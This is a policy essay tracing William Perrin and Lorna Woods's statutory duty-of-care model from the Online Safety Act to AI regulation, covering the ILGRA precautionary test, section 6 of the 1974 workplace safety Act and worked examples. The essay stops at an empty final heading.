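# William Perrin's duty-of-care model of regulation and its application to AI

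## Perrin's model for social media and how it came to be applied to AI

William Perrin is a former British civil servant who, with the lawyer Lorna Woods, designed the model of regulation behind the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Under this model, Parliament places a statutory duty of care on companies, which requires them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a regulator enforces it. Perrin and Woods borrowed the idea from workplace safety law and adapted it to social media. Between 2018 and 2023, Perrin and Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation of which he was a trustee, argued that the same approach suits artificial intelligence.

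Perrin had worked on regulation for years before turning to social media. In *Online harm reduction*, Woods and Perrin (2019) describe Perrin as a driving force behind the creation of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. They say Perrin also worked on energy, gambling and alcohol licensing in the Cabinet Office, Downing Street and the Department of Trade and Industry.

### A platform as a place

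Woods and Perrin had worked together in 2016 on a bill by the MP Anna Turley against malicious communications on social media, prompted by the abuse of women in public life. In October 2017 the government published a green paper that listed online harms but did not settle on policies to deal with them. A few months later they offered to write a series of unpaid blog posts for Carnegie UK, then Carnegie UK Trust, on what those policies might be. The posts grew into the April 2019 report.

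Much of the debate at the time was about whether a platform is a publisher, answerable for what appears on it, or an intermediary with immunity. Woods and Perrin thought neither label fitted, and also that rules about content could not work at the scale of social media. In an early article for the Law Gazette, Perrin compared a social network to "an office, bar, or theme park". Hundreds of millions of people go there to do many different things, and he thought the company that owns the place should protect them from harm while they are there.

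The comparison needs one more step, because other users do most of the threatening and harassing. Woods and Perrin supplied it with an argument about design, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that computer code sets the conditions on which people use the internet. The company writes the software and the terms of service, and decides how much to spend on enforcing them. Those choices encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it, so Woods and Perrin argued that the company should answer for the risks it could reasonably have foreseen.

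The report's summary overstates this by attributing everything that happens on a service to corporate decisions. The body of the report is more careful and includes law, markets and social norms among the influences on behaviour. The proposal needs only this weaker claim, because if design affects how often people come to harm, a regulator can fairly expect the designer to attend to that effect. Harm by design, meaning harm traceable to choices about how a company builds, releases or runs its product, then calls for systemic regulation, in which the regulator examines how the company designs and runs the service rather than individual posts. Woods and Perrin also saw this approach as a protection for free speech.

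Perrin also made an economic argument. When society bears the cost of the harm a company causes, he wrote, the company receives an "implicit subsidy". Making the company pay for prevention applies the polluter pays principle, under which whoever creates a risk bears its cost.

Woods and Perrin modelled their duty on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Too many different things go on in an office or a pub for anyone to write a rule for each, so the Act states the outcome and leaves employers to work out the means. Under the proposed duty, an operator would have to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that users are free from harm arising from the operation or use of the service. The quoted phrase comes from safety law and lets a company decline a precaution whose cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. A second part of the duty covered people who do not use the service,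 with a lower level of protection. An example is a woman whose intimate images someone posts on a site she has never joined.

Around this duty they built a full regime:

- Ofcom would enforce it, with funding from the companies it regulated and the power to impose fines set as a share of turnover.
- Parliament would supply a list of harms to guide the regulator, from harassment to damage to democracy, but the list would not be exhaustive.
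- Services of every size would fall under the duty, though the regulator would expect less of small, low-risk ones. An earlier version had exempted services with fewer than a million UK users, and Woods and Perrin dropped the exemption after critics pointed out that terrible things can happen to children on small networks.
- The regulator would run a harm reduction cycle of measuring harm, requiring action and measuring again.
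- A 2002 government version of the precautionary principle, the ILGRA test, would justify acting before anyone had proved causation.

### The duty in statute and the duty in negligence

English negligence law already had a duty of care, which is easily confused with the one Woods and Perrin proposed. A person who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that was not too remote. A successful claimant receives compensation for an injury that has already happened. Woods and Perrin saw two gaps in this law that matter for social media. Courts are reluctant to compensate mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they rarely hold a defendant liable for what a third party did.

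The fullest account of how negligence would work for AI is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs, published it on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody inflicted deliberately. *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, reports the Taskforce's view that the common law is flexible enough to cope. Contracts will settle most questions of liability, and negligence will govern most of the rest.

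The difficulty grows the further a developer is from the injury. The developer of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, for example, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a foundation model, the general-purpose system on which others build such tools, is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. Even where a duty exists, the claimant must prove what caused the harm, and the AI system may be too opaque for them to do so.

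A statutory duty of care avoids much of this difficulty. Parliament decides who owes the duty, so nobody has to argue the point in court. The regulator can ask whether a company is taking enough care without waiting for someone to be harmed, and it need not show that a particular failing injured a particular person.

The statutory duty does not compensate victims. Perrin's Law Gazette article had included a right to sue, with a regulator to make lawsuits less necessary, but the 2019 report removed that right. Woods and Perrin reasoned that, with legal aid scarce, very few people could afford to sue a large company, and that lawsuits would complicate the regime for companies and courts. They also worried about a "compensation culture". They suggested that designated organisations might bring "super-complaints" to the regulator, and they left existing rights, such as the right to sue for defamation,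 untouched. Under this model, a person injured by an AI system would still have to seek compensation through contract or negligence law, and would face the problems of foreseeability and proof that the Taskforce describes.

### What the Online Safety Act kept and changed

The government adopted the duty of care in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Sir Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State at the time, explained the decision to a House of Lords committee in November 2026, in evidence published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He recalled choosing between a list of dos and don'ts for platforms and a regime of principles built on a duty of care. Woods and Perrin argued for the duty, and Wright called Perrin "the other intellectual godfather" of the approach. Wright was persuaded, and still is, because he thinks a list of rules goes out of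 date almost as soon as it is written. His account is strong evidence of Perrin's influence, because he was the minister who made the choice. It is weaker evidence that the choice was right, because he admitted to feeling parental responsibility for the Act.

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. Woodhouse's overview, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), shows that much of the proposal's structure survived. Ofcom is the regulator but does not resolve individual complaints, and companies must have systems and processes to keep users safe. However, Parliament replaced the single general duty with separate duties tied to kinds of content. Every service in scope must guard against illegal content and take proactive measures against "priority offences" such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also keep them away from certain legal material, including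 content that promotes suicide or eating disorders.

Both the 2019 proposal and the Act list harms, but the proposal's list only gave examples of what was covered by a duty that extended to any reasonably foreseeable harm. The Act's categories define most of the duty, so harms to adults that break no law largely fall outside it. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee that she had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that Ofcom would go further without being explicitly told to. Ofcom's codes concentrate on removing illegal content and checking ages, both of which the Act specifically required.

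Carnegie UK had been complaining about the gap for years. Only three months after the White Paper, Carnegie UK Trust wrote in its *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the government had adopted the duty "though not fully as we envisaged". In evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, Carnegie UK (2022) said that the bill had adopted the proposal "in part". Carnegie UK (2023) went further in its response to the government's AI White Paper, arguing that if ministers had followed the precautionary principle throughout, they would have avoided many of the rows over what counts as harm online and produced a much simpler bill. That may be true, but a general duty leaves more of the definition of harm to the regulator, where the same rows could well have arisen.

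### From social media to AI, 2018 to 2023

AI came into the argument almost at the start, through workplace safety law. In May 2018, when the social media proposal was still a set of blog posts, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara asked the government whether the 1974 Act applied to AI and machine learning software. The question, which Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* reproduces, covered software that controls physical things at work, designs them, or supports human decisions that affect health and safety. The minister answered that suppliers' existing duty to make and test articles for safe use at work applies to AI. Highways Magazine, following Sky News, reported this as a warning that makers of driverless vehicles could face jail, but interest then faded. The question is also the firmest link between Perrin personally and the AI argument. Although it is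 in Stevenson's name, the 2019 note by Carnegie UK Trust identifies Perrin as the person who worked with him on it.

Carnegie UK Trust signed the July 2019 note, which went to a committee then reviewing AI and standards in public life. The note suggested that the committee ask public bodies for the risk assessments and tests they had carried out on their AI systems. It also extended the Trust's reasoning beyond social media, offering the duty of care as a good starting point for any technology that affects end users. Algorithms that promote content fit the model easily because they are design choices, but the Trust conceded that its work did not directly cover deepfakes. It also worried that using AI to find and remove harmful posts dealt with problems after the event and drew attention away from the design of the platform.

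By December 2022 Carnegie UK had taken a firmer position, telling the Science and Technology Committee that existing legal and regulatory frameworks were sufficient for AI. Like many other things companies do, using AI may impose costs on workers, customers or third parties, and regulators have long experience of making companies bear such costs. The 1974 Act would serve as the baseline, each industry's regulators would continue to lead, and Parliament would not need to pass a statute specific to AI.

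A second submission that month shows what this would have meant in practice. Carnegie UK (2022) wrote to the Commons business committee after an Amazon representative had given evidence on the monitoring of warehouse staff. It proposed asking such companies whether anyone had tested the warehouse software for safety, whether any of it had failed, and how they assessed risk when they quickly released new software for robots working close to people. Carnegie UK called dreaming up complicated new laws "displacement activity" because it considered the technology "not in the least exceptional". Both submissions are in Carnegie UK's name and list Maeve Walsh, a Carnegie associate, as the contact.

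The questions are good, but the claim that existing law was sufficient was less well supported. It relied heavily on one ministerial answer about workplaces, and Carnegie UK itself complained that the point had "languished in obscurity". The law may be adequate even if few people know it applies to AI, but nobody had yet shown that it was.

Six months later, Carnegie UK criticised the government's AI White Paper, which proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, working to shared principles, while evidence built up. The proposal looks close to what Carnegie UK had recommended in December, and Carnegie UK still agreed that a new AI regulator would be a mistake. But it called the "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed", because harms would be entrenched before regulators had gathered the evidence they needed to act. It now wanted AI policy to be based on the ILGRA test.

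Carnegie UK also wanted money and legal powers for the regulators. In December it had said that industry or government should provide funds if regulators needed them, and that some mechanism for cooperation would be advisable. In June 2023 it doubted that regulators had the resources or the powers for the job. Ofcom, with about 1,000 staff, had permission to recruit 300 more for online safety alone. Carnegie UK asked for a one-off increase in funding for the larger regulators, followed by charges on AI suppliers. It also asked for statutory powers to share information, because the existing Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was only an informal grouping.

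All this is hard to reconcile with Carnegie UK's claim that existing frameworks were sufficient. Carnegie UK did not withdraw that claim, and even quoted its December evidence at length. The two positions are consistent only on the view that the existing legal duties are adequate but the institutions that enforce them are too weak.

Later evidence supports the worry about institutions. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that the resulting gaps leave some people without redress. The confidence in existing duties has proved less justified. Carnegie UK had counted the Online Safety Bill among the laws that cover AI, relying on a government assurance. But according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the Act covers chatbots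 only where they work as user-to-user or search services or publish pornography, and many standalone chatbots fall outside it.

The June response again lists Walsh as the contact. It describes Perrin as a trustee who, like Woods, received an OBE in 2020 for their work, but it does not credit either with writing the text.

The last document, which no individual signed, dates from September 2023, when the Lords Communications and Digital Committee was examining large language models. Carnegie UK (2023) now applied the approach to foundation models as well as to the products built on them. Companies would assess, reduce and report on risks under an independent regulator. Developers would be responsible for how they build a model, and deployers for how they use it. Carnegie UK wanted AI companies to bear the full cost of their tools, which might mean paying for safety tests or delaying a release.

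Carnegie UK's one worked example was the Bridges case of 2020, in which the courts said that South Wales Police should have checked its facial recognition software for bias. The case arose under equality law and supports the claim only for deployers, such as the police. Carnegie UK gave no comparable example for developers. It also did not say what the developer of a general-purpose model ought to foresee, and the Taskforce later found a duty in negligence hard to establish on that point.

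No statement on AI made under Perrin's own name since 2023 has been found, and the four submissions of 2022 and 2023 are, strictly, statements of Carnegie UK's position.

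## When to act before harm is proved

In 2023, Carnegie UK disagreed with the government about when to act, and based its case on an official paper from 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*. The paper came from the Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), which reported to ministers on how departments assessed risk. ILGRA wanted to end "paralysis by analysis", in which officials put off a decision because the science is uncertain.

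### The ILGRA test

Under the ILGRA test, officials should apply the precautionary principle when two conditions hold, judged on the best scientific advice available in the time they have. The first is that there is good reason to believe something may harm the environment or the health of people, animals or plants. The second is that the consequences or likelihood of harm are too uncertain to assess the risk with enough confidence to inform a decision.

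Officials can show good reason with empirical evidence, an analogy to another product or activity that has proved dangerous, or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would happen. The harm may be unlikely, but worry alone is not enough. ILGRA warned officials never to mistake a lack of evidence of risk for evidence of safety. It also told them to take into account thorough research that finds no evidence of risk.

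The second condition makes the principle narrower than ordinary caution. ILGRA gave the example of a chemical plant that handles well-known toxic products. Regulators treat such a plant strictly, but they understand its hazards and do not need the precautionary principle to justify this. Many of the AI harms people complain about are also understood well enough to regulate without the principle. If a regulator can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people, it can regulate the system on that evidence.

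The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind proposed UK regulations, pointed out in a guidance note of January 2020 that the test is easy to abuse. On their own, the two conditions could be used to support almost any intervention for which the evidence was thin. The Committee therefore expects a department to show that it probably cannot assess the risk in time to intervene effectively. It also ranks the kinds of evidence, with recorded harm at the top and theory at the bottom.

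### Proceeding "at risk"

Carnegie UK, in *Response to AI Strategy White Paper* (2023), traced ILGRA's work to the scares of the late 1990s over BSE (a fatal brain disease of cattle), genetically modified food and nanotechnology. In its account, scientists failed to explain the risks, the media amplified them, and the economy suffered damage. ILGRA's paper cites BSE and genetic modification as hazards on which science could not yet give conclusive answers, but does not mention nanotechnology.

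Carnegie UK thought these scares "conceptually very similar to the current AI moral panic". The comparison is awkward for its argument, because BSE turned out to be a real danger that killed people who had eaten infected beef. A useful test has to work for dangers like BSE as well as for scares that turn out to involve little harm.

The phrase "at risk" comes from Woods and Perrin, not ILGRA. They meant that a company may go ahead with something that might prove harmful while evidence accumulates and a regulator monitors it. The alternative they had in mind was a ban, which politicians often find attractive in the short term. They recommended the precautionary principle to social media companies as protection against politicians who over-react to a moral panic.

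ILGRA's paper partly supports this reading. Officials who apply the principle make assumptions about how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, and use them to build a range of scenarios, including the worst case where possible. They then carry out an ordinary risk assessment on those scenarios and choose a proportionate response, from guidance and research to tougher enforcement. They review the decision as they learn more. ILGRA regarded an outright ban as a last resort and wrote that the principle should not obstruct innovation.

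ILGRA also described licensing regimes for "more serious hazards" such as nuclear power and pesticides. Applicants must supply scientific evidence about the risk, and ILGRA acknowledged that the demands on them can be onerous. Woods and Perrin had little need for this part of the paper when they wrote about social media, but it matters a good deal for AI.

### The argument for acting early on AI

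Woods and Perrin based their argument on how quickly software changes. Social media companies often update their services more than once a day, so by the time a long randomised trial produced results, the product it tested would no longer exist. Unless the company cooperates closely, outside researchers also cannot see enough of what users experience to study harm over the long term. In 2023 Carnegie UK applied this reasoning to AI. It also argued that harms become entrenched while regulators wait, and concluded that a regulator has to act on early evidence.

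The point about speed applies easily to AI. Access has improved since 2023, at least for government. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), leading developers agreed to let governments test their most powerful models. That access was voluntary, and the department added that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it. The claim about entrenchment is the weakest of the three, because Carnegie UK gave no example of it and it is truer of some harms than of others. An employer can stop using a biased recruitment tool in a day, but cannot so easily find and compensate the people it wrongly rejected.

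Even if all three claims are right, they show only that regulators will be uncertain. ILGRA's test also requires good reason to expect harm, which the claims don't provide. For social media, Woods and Perrin pointed to surveys by Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office in which users reported harm. Carnegie UK's two 2023 papers present no comparable evidence of harm from AI, so a regulator would have to show good reason to expect harm for each risk separately.

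Keeping the two conditions apart also helps in assessing a common argument against precaution. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to put a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work). They argue that no past data exist to calibrate such predictions, and that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. The lack of data is no objection to using the ILGRA test, which is meant for cases where data are lacking. Their objection that the estimates are speculative is more serious, because if they are right, there may be no good reason to expect the harm.

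### The government's case for waiting

In its March 2023 White Paper, the government considered specific regulation of foundation models "premature" because of the risk to innovation, as Carnegie UK noted in *Response to House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry* (2023). Sir Patrick Vallance, the former government chief scientific adviser, had reached a similar view in a review of how to regulate digital technologies. In the government's summary, he found that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation".

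Carnegie UK could not understand why Vallance had overlooked ILGRA. It objected in particular to his proposal to move the burden of proof on drones away from their operators, which it thought contradicted both ILGRA's advice and the polluter pays principle. It was heartened that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for the precautionary principle to apply to AI.

In its February 2024 reply to the consultation, DSIT accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued that acting sooner would deprive the UK of some of the benefits of AI and leave it less able to adapt to new risks. But DSIT saw a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies had the least clear legal responsibilities, and a single flaw in one of their models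 could cause harm in many sectors at once.

DSIT wanted to understand the risk before legislating, whereas ILGRA thought that officials should sometimes act because they could not yet understand it. But ILGRA counted research among the possible responses, and by 2024 the government had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and study their risks. A minister could fairly have called that a precautionary measure, though it placed no obligation on companies. ILGRA presumed that whoever creates a hazard should supply at least the information needed for a decision, and in 2024 AI developers did so only by voluntary agreement.

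The worry about innovation is partly justified, because Parliament is slow to correct a bad law. The Online Safety Act took four and a half years to get from White Paper to statute. A general duty of care reduces this problem by leaving the detail to a regulator, which can change it more quickly. But such changes would come too late for a company that had already dropped a useful product because it could not tell what the duty required.

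### UK policy in late 2026

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) places the UK between the European Union, which has been more cautious about AI, and the United States, which has been less willing to address the risks. The UK still has no general AI statute, although the government's language has become much more urgent.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The same Straits Times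 article reports a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The Prime Minister believes there is good reason to expect harm, and the government's experts cannot say whether the safeguards will work. That comes close to meeting both of ILGRA's conditions. An international agreement would be a response of a kind, but it would put no enforceable duty on companies in Britain until Parliament wrote one into law.

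### Whether the test fits generative AI

Bronwyn Howell, who studies the regulation of new technologies, argues that the precautionary approach suits older "big data" systems, which Howell distinguishes from generative models such as ChatGPT. Howell makes the distinction in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by anticipated risk and imposes testing and monitoring on the riskier ones. A related AEI article objects that such risk management tools depend on regulators knowing the consequences and being able to quantify the risks. If they cannot, the rules may delay benefits and give the public a false sense of security. Howell would prefer to regulate specific applications case by case.

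This is a stronger criticism of the AI Act than of ILGRA, whose test applies only when officials cannot quantify the risk. Howell's remedy is close to Carnegie UK's preference for leaving each industry to its existing regulator. But regulating applications one at a time does not address DSIT's worry about a flaw in the underlying model that turns up in many products. Howell's doubt does apply to ILGRA's scenarios, because people use a general-purpose model in so many ways that any list of scenarios will leave some out.

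The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes on the supposed choice between precaution and innovation. Kaivanto imagines a regulator with imperfect evidence about whether a new technology is harmful. The regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a harmless technology or allowing a harmful one, and wants to keep the expected cost of both as low as possible. In Kaivanto's model, it should intervene when the evidence is more than *k* times as likely to arise from a harmful technology as from a harmless one, where:

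*k* = (probability harmless ÷ probability harmful) × (extra cost of wrongly stopping it ÷ extra cost of wrongly allowing it)

As an invented example, suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and the loss from wrongly allowing it would be 10,000 times the loss from wrongly stopping it. Then *k* is about 0.01, and the regulator should intervene unless it finds evidence about 100 times more likely to come from a harmless technology than from a harmful one. Weak tests hardly ever produce evidence that strong, so the regulator intervenes without waiting for more. If wrongly stopping the technology would instead cause a far greater loss than wrongly allowing it, the regulator lets it go ahead. Between these extremes, Kaivanto recommends that the regulator "wait and monitor".

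The weak forms of the two principles are compatible because each describes one end of the same calculation. The strong forms conflict because their supporters treat either safety or innovation as something no other benefit can outweigh. ILGRA shifts the burden of proof towards the company, which Kaivanto associates with strong precaution, but it also weighs costs and benefits, so it can fit that calculation.

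The model does not cover everything Carnegie UK wanted. Kaivanto uses it to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, much as in Woods and Perrin's "at risk" idea. The model works for particular applications of AI, but Kaivanto thinks applying it to foundation models would be "over-reach", because nobody can list all their uses and estimate the loss from each mistake.

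### An illustration: AI and biological weapons

AI models that help people make biological weapons are a harder case for the ILGRA test than any example Perrin or Carnegie UK used.

The best direct evidence on whether there is good reason to expect harm is mildly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. ILGRA would want officials to take this result into account, but a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and we can learn little from it about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

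The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated a much newer model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, which concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This and the theoretical point that expert advice makes difficult laboratory work easier seem enough to count as good reason, since ILGRA accepts even a remote likelihood of harm.

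The condition about uncertainty is easier to meet. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Laboratory trials are too slow to provide that warning. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the end of that year. Even on the Regulatory Policy Committee's stricter reading, officials could reasonably say that they are unlikely to get a proper assessment in time.

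Both conditions hold, but it does not follow that developers should proceed "at risk". Under that approach, the regulator allows the activity, watches for harm and tightens the rules if harm appears, which works only if the harm can still be stopped. Some of the harm social networks do to individuals is permanent, but it builds up across many users, and a regulator can measure and reduce it. With an engineered epidemic, the regulator might have no clear evidence of harm until the epidemic was under way.

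The objection shows that "at risk" fails as a general rule for AI, but it does not refute the test in ILGRA's paper, which advises officials to give more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood, especially when the consequences are irreversible. The UK government's *The principles of managing risks to the public* also ties the precautionary principle to irreversible harm. Together with ILGRA's examples of nuclear power and pesticides, this guidance points towards a licence. A regulator could let most AI products proceed under supervision, and require developers to show an acceptable level of safety before releasing the few models that might seriously help someone make such a weapon.

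Requiring a licence would make biologists wait longer for useful tools. The regulator would also have to identify the dangerous models beforehand, using the kind of test that Mowshowitz distrusts.

Models that anyone can download are harder still to control. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but publishing one is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Kaivanto points out that foundation models that run locally spread easily across borders. A British licence could do little about a model published abroad, which is perhaps the best argument for Burnham's decision to seek an international agreement first.

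## Which duties would fall on AI developers and deployers

Licences would suit only the few most dangerous models. For everything else, Carnegie UK wanted an ordinary duty of care, shared between the developer of an AI system and its deployer. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already divides responsibility similarly between the companies that make workplace equipment and the employers who use it.

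### Why the duty would fall on the company

Harm by design is easier to show for an AI system than for a social network, where regulators must also explain why the company should answer for what other people post. An AI developer selects its training data, decides how much to test and what to test for, and chooses when to release the product and to whom. It also designs the interface, which may encourage people to check an answer or simply to trust it. In its 2023 evidence on large language models, Carnegie UK listed several of these choices, including safety testing, holding back code, honesty about data and keeping bias out of the training set.

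A duty of care only requires a developer to deal with risks it could have foreseen, so it can apply even though the developer does not choose each output and often cannot explain one afterwards. A developer who knows that its model sometimes invents facts can foresee that a medical chatbot built on it will sometimes invent a dose, though nobody can tell which patient will receive it. A clinic that uses the chatbot without having a pharmacist check its answers can foresee the same thing.

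Carnegie UK also had an economic reason for regulating such choices, because part of their cost may fall on people outside the company. If an employer saves £100,000 by not testing a recruitment tool, for example, it keeps the money, while the people the tool wrongly rejects lose the chance of a job. Companies in that position will tend to test too little and release too early. The polluter pays principle makes the firm that takes the decision pay for the tests, so it gains nothing by skipping them.

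This is a good argument for a duty, but a duty to take reasonable steps makes a company pay only for precautions. A company that takes those steps and still injures someone has not broken the duty, so the duty alone would not achieve Carnegie UK's aim of making AI companies bear the full costs of their tools.

It can also be hard to identify the polluter. A biased hiring decision may result from the developer's training data, the employer's settings or both. Carnegie UK argued that each company should answer for its own choices. That seems right, since the developer knows how it trained and tested the model and the employer knows what job it gave the model to do. But it requires rules, like those in the 1974 Act, about who must test what and who must tell whom.

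### What section 6 requires

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". Each of them must:

- ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the design and construction of the article make it safe for people who set, use, clean or maintain it at work;
- carry out or arrange whatever testing this requires;
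- give customers adequate information about the use for which the article was designed or tested, and about the conditions for using it safely;
- send customers revised information, so far as is reasonably practicable, on learning of a serious risk.

Designers and manufacturers must also do any research necessary to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to remove or reduce them.

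These duties cover only matters within a company's control, and only what it does in the course of a business or other undertaking, whether or not for profit. A charity that supplies free software could therefore owe them, but a hobbyist probably would not. A company may rely on someone else's tests where that is reasonable. It need not guard against a danger if it is "shown" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances in which the danger would arise.

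The test of gross disproportion behind "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when a mine roadway collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. A precaution can be compulsory even if the money, time and trouble it takes somewhat outweigh the harm it is likely to prevent. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

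In answer to Lord Stevenson's question HL8200 on 5 June 2018 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), the minister applied section 6 to AI and explained that the Act prescribes no particular tests. Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers must therefore develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". This is a demanding standard for AI, because nobody can try every input that a model might receive.

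The minister gave one answer for all three kinds of software in Stevenson's question. The Act defines an article for use at work as plant, which includes machinery and equipment, or a component of plant, so the answer is most persuasive for software that controls a machine. It is much less clear that a program that only advises a manager is plant. The minister's answer is good evidence of how the government reads the law, but it does not bind a court, and no known prosecution or judgment has tested section 6 on AI software.

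The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, has become slightly firmer about AI. In September 2025 HSE wrote that it "expects" a risk assessment where AI affects health and safety. In its 2026 statement, HSE told employers that the legislation requires one, and that they must also reduce the risk, including from cyber attacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Like Carnegie UK, HSE thinks the law applies whatever the technology.

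HSE offers much less on developers. It regulates AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery, equipment and products, but describes that role in terms of product safety law and does not mention section 6. For 2026/27, eight years after the minister's answer, it plans new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. It is also working with industry on crop sprayers that use AI to pick out targets, and studying how leaving some of their thinking to AI affects people's performance in hazardous industries. Its published plans do not mention software that monitors workers or sets their pace, the example that most concerned Carnegie UK in its evidence on Amazon.

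### An example: software that sets the pace in a warehouse

Suppose an American company develops software that tells each worker in a British warehouse which item to fetch next and how many seconds to take. A British reseller imports the software and sells it to a retailer. Workers who hurry may lift badly, miss breaks or step into the path of a robot. If the software learns its targets from the quickest workers, it may also raise the pace for everyone else.

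If section 6 applies, the developer has to look for these risks before selling the product. It could test the software on people of different ages and builds, over whole shifts because strain may not show up in an hour, and then cap the pace of work and build in breaks. A cap that reduced output by 2 per cent would hardly be grossly disproportionate to a risk of back injuries among hundreds of workers. The developer would also have to tell buyers what weights and shift lengths it had tested, and warn them if injuries at another warehouse revealed a serious risk.

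The reseller cannot simply pass on the developer's brochure. It may rely on the developer's tests only if that is reasonable, so it should at least find out what they covered. As the importer, it also cannot escape liability by pointing out that a company abroad controlled the design. This rule suits AI well because so many of the leading developers are foreign. It may fail, however, if the retailer subscribes directly to a service that runs on the developer's American servers, because it is then unclear whether anybody has imported or supplied an article.

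The retailer, as the employer, must provide a safe system of work and enough training and supervision. It has a similar duty towards people it does not employ, such as agency staff and visiting drivers. It should assess the risk in its own building, where the aisles may be narrower or the loads heavier than in the developer's tests, and consult any union safety representatives. If it switches off the cap, it becomes responsible for the faster pace, though the developer would still have to explain why it made the cap so easy to remove.

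If the retailer commits in writing to specified steps that will make the software safe, such as keeping the cap on, the developer is relieved of its design duty to a reasonable extent. AI companies already publish terms that forbid dangerous uses, but a general clause making the customer responsible for everything would hardly be specific enough.

Updates are harder to cover because section 6, which Parliament wrote for physical equipment, does not deal with them. A factory machine stays much as its maker tested it, but a developer can change the pace of a whole warehouse overnight. Carnegie UK noticed that the Amazon representative had twice told MPs about improving processes "on the fly". It would make sense to treat each significant update as a new design that needs new tests.

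The developer may have built the software on another company's general-purpose foundation model, and that company may know nothing about warehouses. Section 6 is a little more favourable to workers than negligence law, because the model's maker would probably have to show that the danger was unforeseeable. But the prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model is an article for use at work, or a component of one. If the court disagreed, the duty would apply to the developer of the warehouse software but not to the model's maker.

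### The Bridges case

Carnegie UK uses the Bridges case as its example of a deployer's responsibility. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had never taken proper steps to satisfy itself that its facial recognition software was not biased, though the court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police from their own duty.

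The case also shows why a duty on deployers is not enough. The police could not easily check the software because its maker would not explain how it was trained. Section 6 would partly address this by requiring the supplier to provide information.

However, the ruling rested on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A supermarket that uses the same cameras to look for shoplifters is not normally under that duty. Other equality law forbids it to discriminate against customers, but that prohibition is not a duty to check the software before anyone complains.

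### Chatbots at home

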